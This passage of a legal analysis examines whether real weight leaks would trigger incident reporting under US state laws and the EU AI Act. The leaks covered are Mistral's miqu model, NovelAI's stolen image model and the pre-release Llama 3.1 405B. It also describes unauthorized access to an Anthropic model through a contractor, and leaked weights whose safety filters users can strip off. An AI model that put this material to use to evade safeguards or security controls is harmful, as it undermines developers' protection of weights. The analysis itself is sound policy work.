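| Transfer | Doubtful | Yes | No listed harm | Doubtful | Yes |
| **Report required?** | No, no known injury | No, no known injury | No | Unlikely | Disputed |

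## Mistral's leaked model, 2024

Mistral gave its model to a business customer, and one of the customer's employees put it online. The leaker's permission to use the model came from an employer, whereas Meta had given LLaMA directly to individual researchers. The leaked file was a compressed copy, which raises the question of whether such a copy still counts as weights. Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2, so it is also unclear whose training compute counts towards the thresholds.

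### An anonymous upload

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. The same day, someone posted a link to it on 4chan, where the LLaMA torrent had appeared the year before.

The uploader revealed little about the model. The first description on the page, Hugging Face's *miqu 70b*, called it the "First model in the potential series" and listed its prompt format (the layout in which users must enter requests) as Mistral's. miqudev's page *miqu-1-70b* offered three versions of the model, compressed to different degrees, in files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes.

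The model soon attracted attention for its performance. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests by users. On one benchmark, it ranked second to GPT-4.

People disagreed about where the model had come from. Some suspected Mistral of leaking it deliberately, since the company had released Mixtral through an unexplained torrent. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". In a discussion on Hugging Face, one user thought it was a leak of Mistral Medium, a commercial model. Others suggested a "frankenmerge", which combines parts of existing models, or a model fine-tuned on text generated by Mistral Medium.

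If either of the last two theories had been right, Mistral would have had no leak of weights to report. Anyone can merge published models, and a customer can collect a model's answers through an API without receiving its weights.

### Mistral's explanation and response

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on X on 31 January, in a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024). He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said the file was a quantised (compressed) and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly".

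Mensch said Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, because it wanted to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The main training finished on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. The leaked model was therefore about four months old, and Mensch said the company had made good progress since.

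Mensch didn't explain the watermark, which could have been a pattern hidden in the weights or in the model's output. If Mistral had marked each customer's copy differently, the watermark could have shown whose copy leaked, though Mistral may also have learned this from the customer. Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee.

Mistral does not appear to have asked Hugging Face to remove the files. Instead, Mensch proposed an edit titled "Might consider attribution" to the page of the leaker, miqudev, and the page's history shows that the edit was merged. In the discussion beneath the edit, users congratulated Mensch and asked him to publish the uncompressed weights. One suggested a licence called "apache-2.0-but-leaked". In April 2025, more than a year later, the page still offered all three files.

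### Whose permission counts

The states' weights clause covers "unauthorized" access without specifying who has to authorize it. This hardly mattered for LLaMA, because Meta approved each researcher. But in the later case, Mistral gave its customer permission to have the weights, and the customer presumably gave its employee permission to use them.

The employer's permission can't be enough to authorize the posting. Even if the customer's managers had told the employee to post the file, the customer could not give away a right that Mistral had never given it. Otherwise, a customer could authorize any leak by approving it, and the developer would have nothing to report.

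The developer's permission isn't always enough either. A contract might allow the customer's staff to use the model, while the customer restricts it to a team of six engineers. If someone in sales finds the file on a shared drive and copies it, the customer has excluded that person, even though Mistral has not specifically done so. It would be odd to call the access authorized just because the person worked for the customer.

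The employee's access should count as authorized only if the developer allowed the customer to share the weights with its staff and the customer allowed this employee to use them. The same test works for the EU Code's term "unauthorised actor", which also doesn't specify whose authorization matters.

This could change the result even on the entry reading, under which only permission to get in matters. An engineer on the project had that permission and the person in sales did not, though a court might ask whether a company policy was enough to deny it or whether the customer needed a technical barrier. Mensch didn't say in his statement which kind of employee leaked the model, and Mistral has not published the customer's contract.

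A developer may also have trouble finding out who opened the file, because those records are probably on the customer's servers. The state laws don't require the customer to hand them over. To answer a regulator's questions, the developer would need a right to those records in its contract.

The posting itself was still unauthorized. The uploader used a pseudonym and named no employer, so nobody downloading the file could reasonably have thought that the customer, let alone Mistral, had approved the posting.

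### Whether a quantised copy is still the weights

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. Quantisation saves space by storing the weights at lower precision. Software typically divides the weights into small blocks, records a scale factor for each block, and rounds each weight in the block to one of a few permitted values. Four bits allow 16 values and five bits allow 32. Including the scale factors, the largest leaked file uses about 5.6 bits per weight and the smallest about 2.9.

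A quantised model is usually a little less accurate, but it needs much less memory. One user in the discussion of Mensch's edit claimed to run the leaked model on an ordinary processor in a rented server costing $30 a month, and to get answers to shorter requests in under a minute.

Another user soon converted the leaked model back to 16-bit numbers, which restored the format but could not recover the detail lost in rounding. The converted file was easier to fine-tune, so compression was little obstacle to anyone who wanted to change the model's behaviour.

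California's law, in AGORA's copy, defines a model weight as a "numerical parameter" of a frontier model that training adjusts and that plays a part in turning the model's inputs into outputs. The New York and Illinois definitions are the same. A developer could argue that the rounded numbers aren't weights, because training produced the original numbers and a later step rounded them.

That argument is weak. A rounded weight keeps most of what the original learned in training and does the same job when the model runs. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and round them to 16 bits for release, so a strict reading could exclude the files that everyone calls weights. That reading would also let a thief put a frontier model outside the definition by compressing it first.

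Compression also doesn't change how much computation went into training. A quantised copy of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations should still count as a frontier model. The result would be different for a small model trained on the large one's answers, because that model has its own weights and its developer might have used very little compute.

The Code's definition of exfiltration is easier to apply because it covers "weights or associated assets". A quantised file that did not count as weights would almost certainly count as an associated asset. The state laws have no category for associated assets, but they do list "modification" of the weights. If the customer's employee quantised the weights without permission, a regulator could call that an unauthorized modification. The developer could reply that making a smaller copy left the original unchanged.

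The employee may not have quantised the model. An unnamed user in the attribution discussion claimed that Mistral had given some partners an already quantised version. Mensch's description of the leaked file fits that account, but he didn't confirm it.

People also built new models from the leaked one. Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes a model made by stacking three overlapping sections of the 16-bit conversion, layers 0 to 40, 20 to 60 and 40 to 80. Its maker credited the "leaked model" and recommended Mistral's official ones instead. The extra parameters were copies of the leaked ones, so calling it a different model would not be a convincing reason to ignore an injury it caused.

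### Training compute for a model built on Llama 2

The "70b" in the leaked model's name matches the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters. Meta trained that version on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 1/12 of the EU threshold and 1/119 of the states' threshold. Mistral has not published how much training it added. To reach 10²⁵ operations, it would have needed to train the model on about 22 trillion more tokens, 11 times as many as Meta had used. To exceed 10²⁶, it would have needed about 236 trillion. Mistral had only about ten weeks, from Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023 to September, when Mensch said the main training ended. The leaked model was almost certainly below both thresholds, so the leak as it happened would fail the coverage test everywhere.

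For a larger model, it would matter which company's compute counts towards the threshold. The state laws add the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run, and they don't require the same company to have done both. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* likewise describes the threshold as cumulative. On that reading, Meta's 8.4 × 10²³ operations count towards the total for Mistral's model.

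But they don't necessarily count towards Mistral's status as a frontier developer, and only frontier developers have to report. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a second company uses another 4 × 10²⁵ to improve it. The improved model's total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ passes the threshold. However, California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, and neither company has done so alone. If a customer of the second company leaked the improved model and somebody was hurt, perhaps neither company would have to report it.

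Illinois may have avoided this gap. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's enrolled bill covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. Those specifications include the original training run, so a regulator could argue that the first company's computing power counts toward the second company's total. The second company could respond that it "used" only the computing power for its own training.

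The Commission's guidelines also count the compute behind the original weights, but they set a separate test for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model based on Llama 2 70B, that would be 2.8 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 670 billion tokens of further training. Mistral may well have passed that threshold, but nobody outside the company can check. Even if it had, it would have been the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model, with no duty to report serious incidents.

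### No recorded injury

Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder mentioned a death, an injury or any malicious use of the leaked model. Both published within days of the leak, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence about what happened later.

The complaints on Hugging Face were about ownership. On 7 February a user named BarraHome filed a report titled *Ethical issue(s)*, which described the 16-bit conversion as "Stolen from Mistral", and closed it the same day. In the attribution discussion, another user warned that an unreleased model might have serious hidden faults, but didn't identify any.

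Mistral may have lost some business because the leak let people run for free a model it had supplied to selected customers. That kind of loss probably wouldn't make a leak reportable under the states' weights clause or the EU Act.

The 103-billion-parameter model built from the leak was still on Hugging Face in August 2026, so it could still cause an injury, and Mistral might not hear of it. The EU Act's looser causal test might require the developer of a covered model to report a serious injury caused by a stranger's altered copy years after the leak. The developer could more easily attribute the injury to the alterations under the state laws.

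### When Mistral knew

Mistral knew about the leak by 31 January, when Mensch confirmed it. It may have known earlier. The files had been online for about three days, users were already discussing a Mistral leak, and the company could have compared the files with its own model or checked for the watermark.

A rumour on a message board isn't normally enough for a reasonable belief that a leak has occurred, but the situation is different when the developer can test the rumour by downloading a file. A company that watermarks its weights to trace leaks would have trouble explaining why it waited a week to check the file for the watermark.

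If the model had been covered and Mistral had learned on 31 January that the file was genuine and that someone had used it to injure a person, New York and Illinois would have required a report by 3 February and California by 15 February. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting exfiltration would have been 5 February, or 2 February if Mistral had recognised the file on the day of the upload. Article 55 of the Act requires only that providers report without undue delay, although BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents the five-day deadline as specified in the Act.

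The customer might have found out first, for example if the employee had told a colleague. The state deadlines depend on what the developer discovers or learns, and those laws don't require the customer to warn the developer. New York's amending bill, as introduced (New York State Assembly, 2026), also starts the 72 hours when someone makes a "determination" that an incident has occurred. The bill doesn't specify who makes it, but the developer has the duty to report, so a customer's private conclusion probably wouldn't start the 72 hours.

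### The same leak with a covered model

Even if Mistral's own training had taken the model past 10²⁶ operations, the company would have had nothing to report under the state laws, because there was no known injury. If there had been an injury, the leak would probably have been a listed event, and the case would have been somewhat stronger than for the LLaMA torrent.

The two leaks differ in where the weights were kept. An approved LLaMA researcher could store them on any computer, but a company would normally keep a supplier's unreleased model on its own systems, where someone was responsible for protecting it. An employee who moved the model from there to a public website exfiltrated it in the ordinary sense of the word, even if Mistral's contract didn't name a particular server.

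Under the terms reading, access must follow the contract, so the result again depends on when the employee decided to leak the file. A late decision would help Mistral more than it would have helped Meta, because the LLaMA leaker's computer had to keep reading the weights to supply the torrent, while Hugging Face's servers supplied the Mistral file once it was uploaded.

Mensch's tolerance of the leak creates a problem for the recipient reading, which treats a stranger's download as unauthorized access. People who downloaded the model on 28 January plainly had no permission from Mistral, but someone who did so in March could point out that Mensch had visited the page, asked for credit and left the files up. Tolerating a leak is not the same as licensing the model, and the users who asked for an official release evidently knew that. But if tolerance did count as permission, a developer could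 weaken its own duty to report by not objecting. Meta could not have made that argument because it sent takedown notices.

Mistral could also have cited Mensch's phrase "distributed quite openly" to claim that the weights were already released, but that would be difficult to argue because he said in his next sentence that Mistral was working with "a few selected customers".

For New York's law to apply, the model must also be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Mistral is based in Paris, and the customer's location is unknown. If a New Yorker ran a leaked copy, the model might count as "operating" in the state, although it would be surprising if a stranger's download could bring a French company under the law.

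Under the EU Act alone, Mistral would have had no listed harm to report. But it has signed the Code, so it would have had to consider the Code's five-day deadline. The leak fits the Code's definition of exfiltration if the customer's server was "secure storage" and the employee was not authorised to send the file elsewhere. Mistral could still have argued that a leak without a listed harm is not a serious incident.

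In the table, we assume that the model is covered. For the entry reading, we also assume that the employee's job included access to the weights. The last row is based on the recorded harm.

| Reading | State laws | EU Act alone | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | No | No listed harm | No |
| Terms | Depends on when the employee decided to leak | No listed harm | Depends on when the employee decided to leak |
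| Recipient | Yes, at least for the early downloads | No listed harm | No |
| Transfer | Probably | No listed harm | Probably, if the customer's server was secure storage |
| **Report required?** | No, no known injury | No | Disputed |

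## Two comparison leaks

LLaMA and Mistral's model both apparently leaked through people who were allowed to have them, and neither model was large enough for today's laws to cover. Two other leaks differ on these points. In October 2022 an intruder stole the image model behind NovelAI, an online service, so whether a partner had permission is not at issue. In July 2024 the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk, reportedly appeared online the day before Meta published them.

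### NovelAI: theft by an outsider

Anlatan, a company in Wilmington, Delaware, runs NovelAI, a subscription website for writing stories and generating pictures. On 3 October 2022 Anlatan added an image generator that used its own version of Stable Diffusion, a model anyone could already download. Three days later an intruder took the company's source code, and copies of the image model soon spread online. Customers used the model through the website and never received its weights, so they had no copy to leak.

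Anlatan's further training made the file worth stealing. In a blog post about the model, NovelAI described comparing training runs on requests such as a picture of the virtual singer Hatsune Miku in a red dress. In some versions, the red spread into her hair and eyes.

Anlatan gave its account of the spread in a takedown notice that GitHub (2022) published that November. It accused a user of distributing "our model and development code" for the second time, and asked GitHub to remove the user's repository and more than 20 copies of it. The repository's name included "4chan" and "lowvram". The second term suggests a version for graphics cards with little memory, which nobody could have run without the weights.

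A Hugging Face post, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* (the Japanese means "suspected copyright infringement"), provides some further evidence that the thief took weights as well as code. It quotes a complaint to Google, dated 12 November 2022 and attributed to Anlatan, about leaked checkpoint files, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Another user dismissed the post as spam, so Anlatan's notice to GitHub is the better evidence.

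The theft as it happened would fail the coverage test. Anlatan doesn't appear to have published its training compute, but a model that people could run on a home graphics card in 2022 almost certainly took far fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. The state laws also cover only general-purpose models, and a generator of anime pictures might not count as one at any size. The second pass therefore has to assume that the stolen model was large and general-purpose.

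On that assumption, the theft is a listed event under the state laws on all four readings. The intruder had no permission to enter and no licence that could excuse the access. The people who later downloaded the files had no permission either, and the files had left the place where Anlatan kept them.

Anlatan answered no when asked on GitHub's notice form whether it had "technological measures in place to control access" to the work. A developer might cite that answer to argue otherwise, but it is poor evidence that the repository was open to everyone. The question is there for complaints about tools that defeat copy protection, and Anlatan wrote elsewhere in the notice that the user had no authorization to access its original repository.

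Even so, Anlatan would have had nothing to report to California, New York or Illinois without a death or bodily injury. Its complaints were about piracy. The reporting deadline would not have started for a developer in its position, even if the developer knew that a criminal had stolen its model, saw strangers share it for eight weeks and had lawyers pursue the copies.

A regulator's best counterargument would be that the injury phrase applies only to "exfiltration". The argument is no stronger in a clear case of theft, but it matters more here than in a partner leak because the intruder's access was plainly unauthorized.

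Whether a leak is reportable also depends on the type of harm. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, the image model Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked on 4chan before its release, and users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. Humiliation and a damaged reputation are not bodily injuries, so deepfakes made with a stolen model would not normally meet the states' harm condition. They could meet the EU Act's, for example if misusing a real person's image breached data-protection law, so a developer could have to report the same theft in the EU but not in California.

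The Code of Practice would also be easier to apply here than to the partner leaks. The intruder was clearly an "unauthorised actor", and a company's own repository should count as "secure storage". If Anlatan had signed the Code and discovered the theft the day it happened, its first report would have been due by 11 October. Anlatan could still have disputed the duty to report by arguing that the theft had caused none of the harms in Article 3(49).

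### Llama 3.1 405B: a leak before an open release

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. That day, the newsletter GenAI360 reported in *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* that the model had "allegedly" leaked on Hugging Face the day before and that 4chan users could download it. GenAI360 put the model's size at almost 820 gigabytes, while NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* put it at about 764 gigabytes. NewBeeNLP dated the report of the leak to the early morning of 23 July.

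These accounts probably agree. Computers often count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes instead of a billion, and 764 gigabytes counted that way is about 820 billion bytes. Early morning on 23 July in China, where NewBeeNLP's readers are, was still 22 July in the United States. The size is also about right for a genuine copy, since 405 billion weights at two bytes each take up 810 gigabytes. But anyone can make a file of that size, so the match doesn't prove the copy was genuine, and Meta does not appear to have confirmed the leak.

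Dataconomy (2024) reported that leaked test results for the model were also circulating. None of the reporting definitions would cover test results, which are not weights.

It is unclear who leaked the file. NewBeeNLP thought the owner of a Hugging Face repository had failed to make it private in time. Meta named Hugging Face and Kaggle, another hosting site, as its download partners, according to a repost of its announcement, *Meta has released and open-sourced Llama 3.1 in three different sizes*. A host would presumably need the files before launch day, but nobody has shown that either company was the source.

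#### The size test

Meta trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens, using over 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Taking 15 trillion as the number of tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's figure is about 3.8 × 10²⁵, which the researcher Andy Matuschak also records in his notes, *LLaMA*. The higher figure corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. By either figure, the model used more than three times the compute at which the EU Act presumes systemic risk, but less than two-fifths of the state laws' threshold.

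The leak as it happened would therefore fail the coverage test in the three states.

In the EU, Meta would have struggled to contest the presumption in 2024. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks the model third of the 67 that Epoch was tracking when the model was released. But the leak came a day before the public release, so Meta could argue that the model was not yet on the market and that the duty to report did not apply. The Commission might answer that giving the model to hosting companies for distribution had already placed it on the market.

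#### Permission that arrives a day later

None of the definitions makes an exception for weights that the developer is about to publish, and a plan to release them does not authorize anyone to take them early. The following shows what changes at release, assuming the model is covered everywhere and its developer has signed the Code.

| | 22 July, before the release | 23 July, after the release |
|---|---|---|
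| A stranger's download | No permission from Meta | Permitted under Meta's licence |
| State duty to describe and follow security measures for unreleased weights | Applies | No longer applies to this version |
| EU Act's duties on providers | Arguably not yet | Apply |
| Code's security commitment | Applies | Ends for this version |

To download the official release from Hugging Face, users still had to share their contact details, and Meta's licence set terms for using, copying and distributing the model. Someone who used the 4chan link on 23 July skipped those steps. On the recipient reading, that download was technically unauthorized, even though they could have got the same file by filling in a form.

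If the repository's owner forgot to make it private, the result for the period before the release depends on the reading. On the entry reading, people who opened the public page did not have unauthorized access, because nothing kept them out. On the recipient reading they did, because a mistaken privacy setting is not permission from Meta. The transfer reading is harder to apply because the owner may have been allowed to upload the file and never meant to send it to the public, in which case the file moved outward only when strangers downloaded it.

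The Code covers an accident somewhat better. If the repository counts as secure storage because it should have been private, the strangers are unauthorised actors who took the file directly from it.

Under the state laws, the leak would again be reportable only if somebody was hurt, and the planned release would make this harm condition harder to meet. If someone used the leaked copy to hurt a person on 30 July, Meta could argue that the attacker could have downloaded the official copy a week earlier. That argument would fail only if the attacker caused or prepared the injury during the roughly one day between the leak and the release.

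A signatory that learned of the leak on 22 July would have had to send its first report under the Code by 27 July, if the five-day deadline covers leaks that harm nobody. By then the model was already available for the AI Office to download. The Commission could reasonably treat such a report as a low priority, but the wording of Measure 9.3 does not exempt the signatory from sending it. The report could still be useful, because a badly protected repository may also hold models that the developer does not intend to publish.

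#### What the early release adds to the risk

At 100 megabits per second, a typical speed for a home connection, 820 gigabytes take about 18 hours to download, which would use up most of a day's head start. According to Meta's documentation, the model needed about 750 gigabytes of disk space and two server nodes, so hardly anyone could have run an uncompressed copy before the official release.

Missing safeguards add little either. Meta published a companion filter, Llama Guard, and charts from its paper, reproduced by Notebookcheck, show fewer dangerous responses across 13 categories when the filter checks inputs and outputs. A leaked file wouldn't include the filter, but people who download the official weights can also leave it off. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless" with open weights (*Open-weight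 AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

More seriously, a leak means the developer can no longer change its mind about releasing the model. If Meta's testers had found a dangerous ability on the afternoon of 22 July, Meta could have postponed the release, but it could not have recalled the copies on 4chan. When a leak comes the day before launch, this matters only if testers discover a problem late, which is unlikely. It would matter much more weeks earlier, when testing was unfinished and the developer might still decide to train the model further or keep it private.

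That is a reason for a reporting law to apply regardless of the developer's release plans. A planned release can be delayed or cancelled, and an agency that receives a report within days of a leak cannot yet tell whether the leak will be harmless. If the developer does publish the model on schedule, it can close the matter with a short final report.

### Candidates from 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no well-documented public case of model weights being leaked or stolen in 2025 or 2026, through a partner or otherwise. Several incidents are similar enough to be mistaken for one.

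The closest case to a partner leak involved Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had described as too dangerous for general release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April 2026 that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had used the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access, along with leaked information about Anthropic's past practice, to guess where the model was located.

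The contractor's position raises the same question as a partner leak about the limits of permission, but there is no report that anyone copied the weights. The group ran the model where Anthropic kept it, and Anthropic could still cut off their access. The states' clause requires access to "the model weights", and using a model through an interface does not give that access. Such use would not be exfiltration under the Code either, although a signatory might have to explain how its protections against unauthorised access had failed.

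In May 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP stole 450 Mistral repositories containing source code and training data, according to *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. The hackers had put malware in software packages, and it collected the passwords and keys of developers who used them. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported that Mistral confirmed the hackers had compromised a code management system, but said the affected data was not part of its core repositories. Mistral also said its research and testing environments were safe.

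Botcrawl, a security news site, reported that there was no public confirmation that the stolen material included weights. It is unlikely to have included a large model, because the hackers advertised only five gigabytes. That is enough for about 2.5 billion weights at two bytes each, while even the smallest version of the Mistral model that leaked in 2024 took up 25.5 gigabytes. In September 2026 Mistral denied a separate claim that its full source code was for sale and said it had found no evidence of a compromise, according to Toolradar's *Mistral AI in the Media*.

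Stolen code falls outside the states' weights clause, no matter how valuable it is. The Code is less clear, because its definition of exfiltration includes assets "associated" with the weights. TeamPCP claimed to have code for training, fine-tuning and delivering models. If that code was for a model with systemic risk, Mistral, as a signatory, would have had to consider whether the code was an associated asset. The AI Office could usefully clarify whether "associated" assets include code that is of little use without the weights.

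Two more incidents involved code. Anthropic published 500,000 lines of the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The "theft" in that title refers to Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies had used networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, which doesn't require a copy of its weights. Suno, an AI music company, said that an intrusion it identified in November 2025 had mainly exposed outdated source code, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*.

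OpenAI's gpt-oss models are the closest match to Llama 3.1. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* reports that repositories with names such as "gpt-oss-120b" appeared before the release and then vanished, and that the accounts hosting them featured OpenAI staff. Daws (2025), in *Leak suggests OpenAIs open-source AI model release is imminent*, described deleted repositories and configuration files, which set out a model's structure. This evidence does not show that outsiders copied the weights. Commenters on skadamat's Hacker News thread, *OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face*, disagreed about whether the exposure was an accident.

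OpenAI published the models on 5 August 2025, four days after Daws's article. Even the technical details revealed little, since OpenAI used only publicly known components in the models' architecture, as Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out (Fortune, 2025).

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no weights leaked in those two years. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because people posted the weights publicly. A spy or competitor who stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and under the state laws the developer would have no duty to report it until someone was hurt.

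## Earlier and wider definitions that would have caught more leaks

Legislators in California and New York have written definitions under which a developer might have had to report a leak before anyone was hurt. California's legislature passed one in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. New York's legislature passed one in 2025 and later replaced it. SB 53's weights clause also had no injury requirement until legislators added one shortly before the final votes in September 2025.

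### The six events in New York's first version

The original RAISE Act, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), counted "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights as a "safety incident" if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A large developer had to report the incident within 72 hours, and the attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The act defined none of the six terms. The law firm Hunton repeats them without explanation in its summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025).

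The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, had used the same six terms a year earlier. Under the bill, an event would have counted if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring".

The two tests differ slightly. SB 1047 required the event itself to raise the risk, while New York's version required evidence that the risk was higher, which an event could provide without raising it. If a burglar copied a model's weights and the police recovered the only copy that evening, the risk would be about the same as before, but the theft might show that the developer's security was much weaker than anyone had thought.

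Both texts defined "critical harm" narrowly. In New York it meant death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing, with no meaningful human intervention, what would be a serious crime if a person did it. For most of its categories, SB 1047 required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A leak could be reportable before any such harm occurred, but only if the developer had reason to think the leak had made it more likely.

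For partner leaks, the important words are "misappropriation" and "inadvertent release". People can misappropriate things they were allowed to handle, as an accountant does when she embezzles a client's money. A partner's employee who posts weights she was authorized to access does something similar. An inadvertent release doesn't require wrongdoing, so it would cover a customer who put the file in a public folder by mistake.

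SB 1047 also dealt with altered copies. Its "covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies and copies changed after training in ways other than fine-tuning, which would include a quantised file. But according to the bill's digest, developers had to report incidents affecting a covered model or any derivative "controlled by the developer". A developer could argue that it didn't control the copy on a customer's server. The best reply is that this copy held the covered model's own weights, so its theft affected the covered model too.

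### LLaMA and Mistral under New York's first version

Both models were too small for the original RAISE Act, which required more than 10²⁶ operations and a computing cost above $100 million. The following assumes they were large enough.

The LLaMA torrent would have been a listed event even if the leaker's access was authorized, because posting the file on 4chan went well beyond what Meta's licence allowed and so fits "misappropriation". Presser's download from Meta's server fits "unauthorized access". The obstacle would have been the risk test. The misuses the senators cited in their letter fall far short of a weapon that injures 100 people, so without better evidence of danger, Meta would probably have had nothing to report.

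Mistral's leak is also easier to classify under this list. The customer's employee had no right to give the model away, so the posting was a misappropriation whether or not the employee's job included access to the weights. The risk test would again have been hard to meet, because the model was about four months old and anyone could already download Mixtral, which was not far behind it. Nobody had identified a dangerous ability that the leak made newly available. Mensch asked for attribution and left the files online, which suggests that he also saw little danger in them.

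A leak of a more capable model would meet the test more easily. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that some of its biology evaluations showed its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, quotes the passage. If the weights of such a model leaked, people could remove its safeguards, and OpenAI could no longer refuse their requests. OpenAI's own test results would then be good evidence of an increased risk.

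This makes the duty depend heavily on what the developer has already tested. New York's version required large developers to record their safety tests before deployment, but a thief might take a model before anyone had tested it. The developer would then have little evidence either way, even though an untested model could be the most worrying kind to lose.

The act also limited when harm done by someone else counted. If a person misused the model, the harm counted only if three conditions were met:

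- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it;
- the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities;
- a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

A developer that had sent a partner an unencrypted copy would probably meet all three conditions. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution could argue that it did not meet the third, so misuse of the leaked copy would not be a critical harm and the leak would not have to be reported. This is a poor result for a reporting law, because the authorities need to know about the leak in both cases, and a developer would be reluctant to file a report implying its security was inadequate.

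### How SB 53 came to require an injury

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, added reporting rules to SB 53 in July 2025. He called the text "a working draft", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The 8 July version replaced SB 1047's six terms with the three in today's law: unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of weights. It did not require these events to cause harm or meet a risk test. The clause on loss of control did require death, injury or property damage, so the drafters had evidently considered where to require harm.

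The July version also covered more models. A company qualified as a large developer if it had trained, or begun to train, one model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It had to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including much smaller ones. If a hacker had stolen a model the size of LLaMA from such a company, the company would have had 15 days to report the theft, even if nobody was hurt.

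At the 16 July hearing, the committee did not change the weights clause but made other parts of the bill stricter. One amendment would have required developers to report when a model first reached a danger threshold they had set themselves. Another limited the bill to developers with annual revenue above $100 million.

By 5 September the weights clause required death or bodily injury and covered only frontier models. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) that the bill had come back to the committee because it had been "substantially amended on the Assembly floor". The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns", including limiting certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm".

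That sentence helps clarify whether the injury phrase applies to the whole weights clause or only to exfiltration. The committee can only have meant the weights clause, because the clauses on catastrophic harm and loss of control already required harm in July, and the deception clause gained a requirement of increased risk, not actual harm. If unauthorized access still counted without an injury, the category would not be limited to events that result in harm. A court may not rely much on a committee analysis, but this one supports applying the injury phrase to the whole clause, which is the reading the grammar already favours.

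The committee did not revise its stated purpose for the reports. Both analyses describe a system in which "potential harms are identified and mitigated before escalating into catastrophes". That purpose fits the July clause, but it fits badly with a clause under which the developer reports a theft only after someone has been hurt.

The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the amendments by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

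| Text | Events involving weights | What else the event needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, escape | A demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act as first passed, 2025 | The same six | Demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Unauthorized access, modification, exfiltration | Nothing |
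| SB 53 as enacted | The same three | Death or bodily injury |

None of these texts both used the longer list and required developers to report every event on it. Under the first two, a partner leak was clearly a listed event but might not have been risky enough to report. Under the July version of SB 53, the developer would not have needed to assess the risk but could still have argued that a partner's access was authorized.

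### The dispute over the harm condition

The committee did not record who asked for the injury requirement. The opponents' letters contain arguments that support it, although most of them were about the bill as a whole.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that the July bill made companies prepare for hypothetical risks instead of "actual, demonstrable harms". It was mainly objecting to the required safety protocols. The objection is weaker for leaks, because a developer whose weights are on BitTorrent has a real event to report. The report would also have been short.

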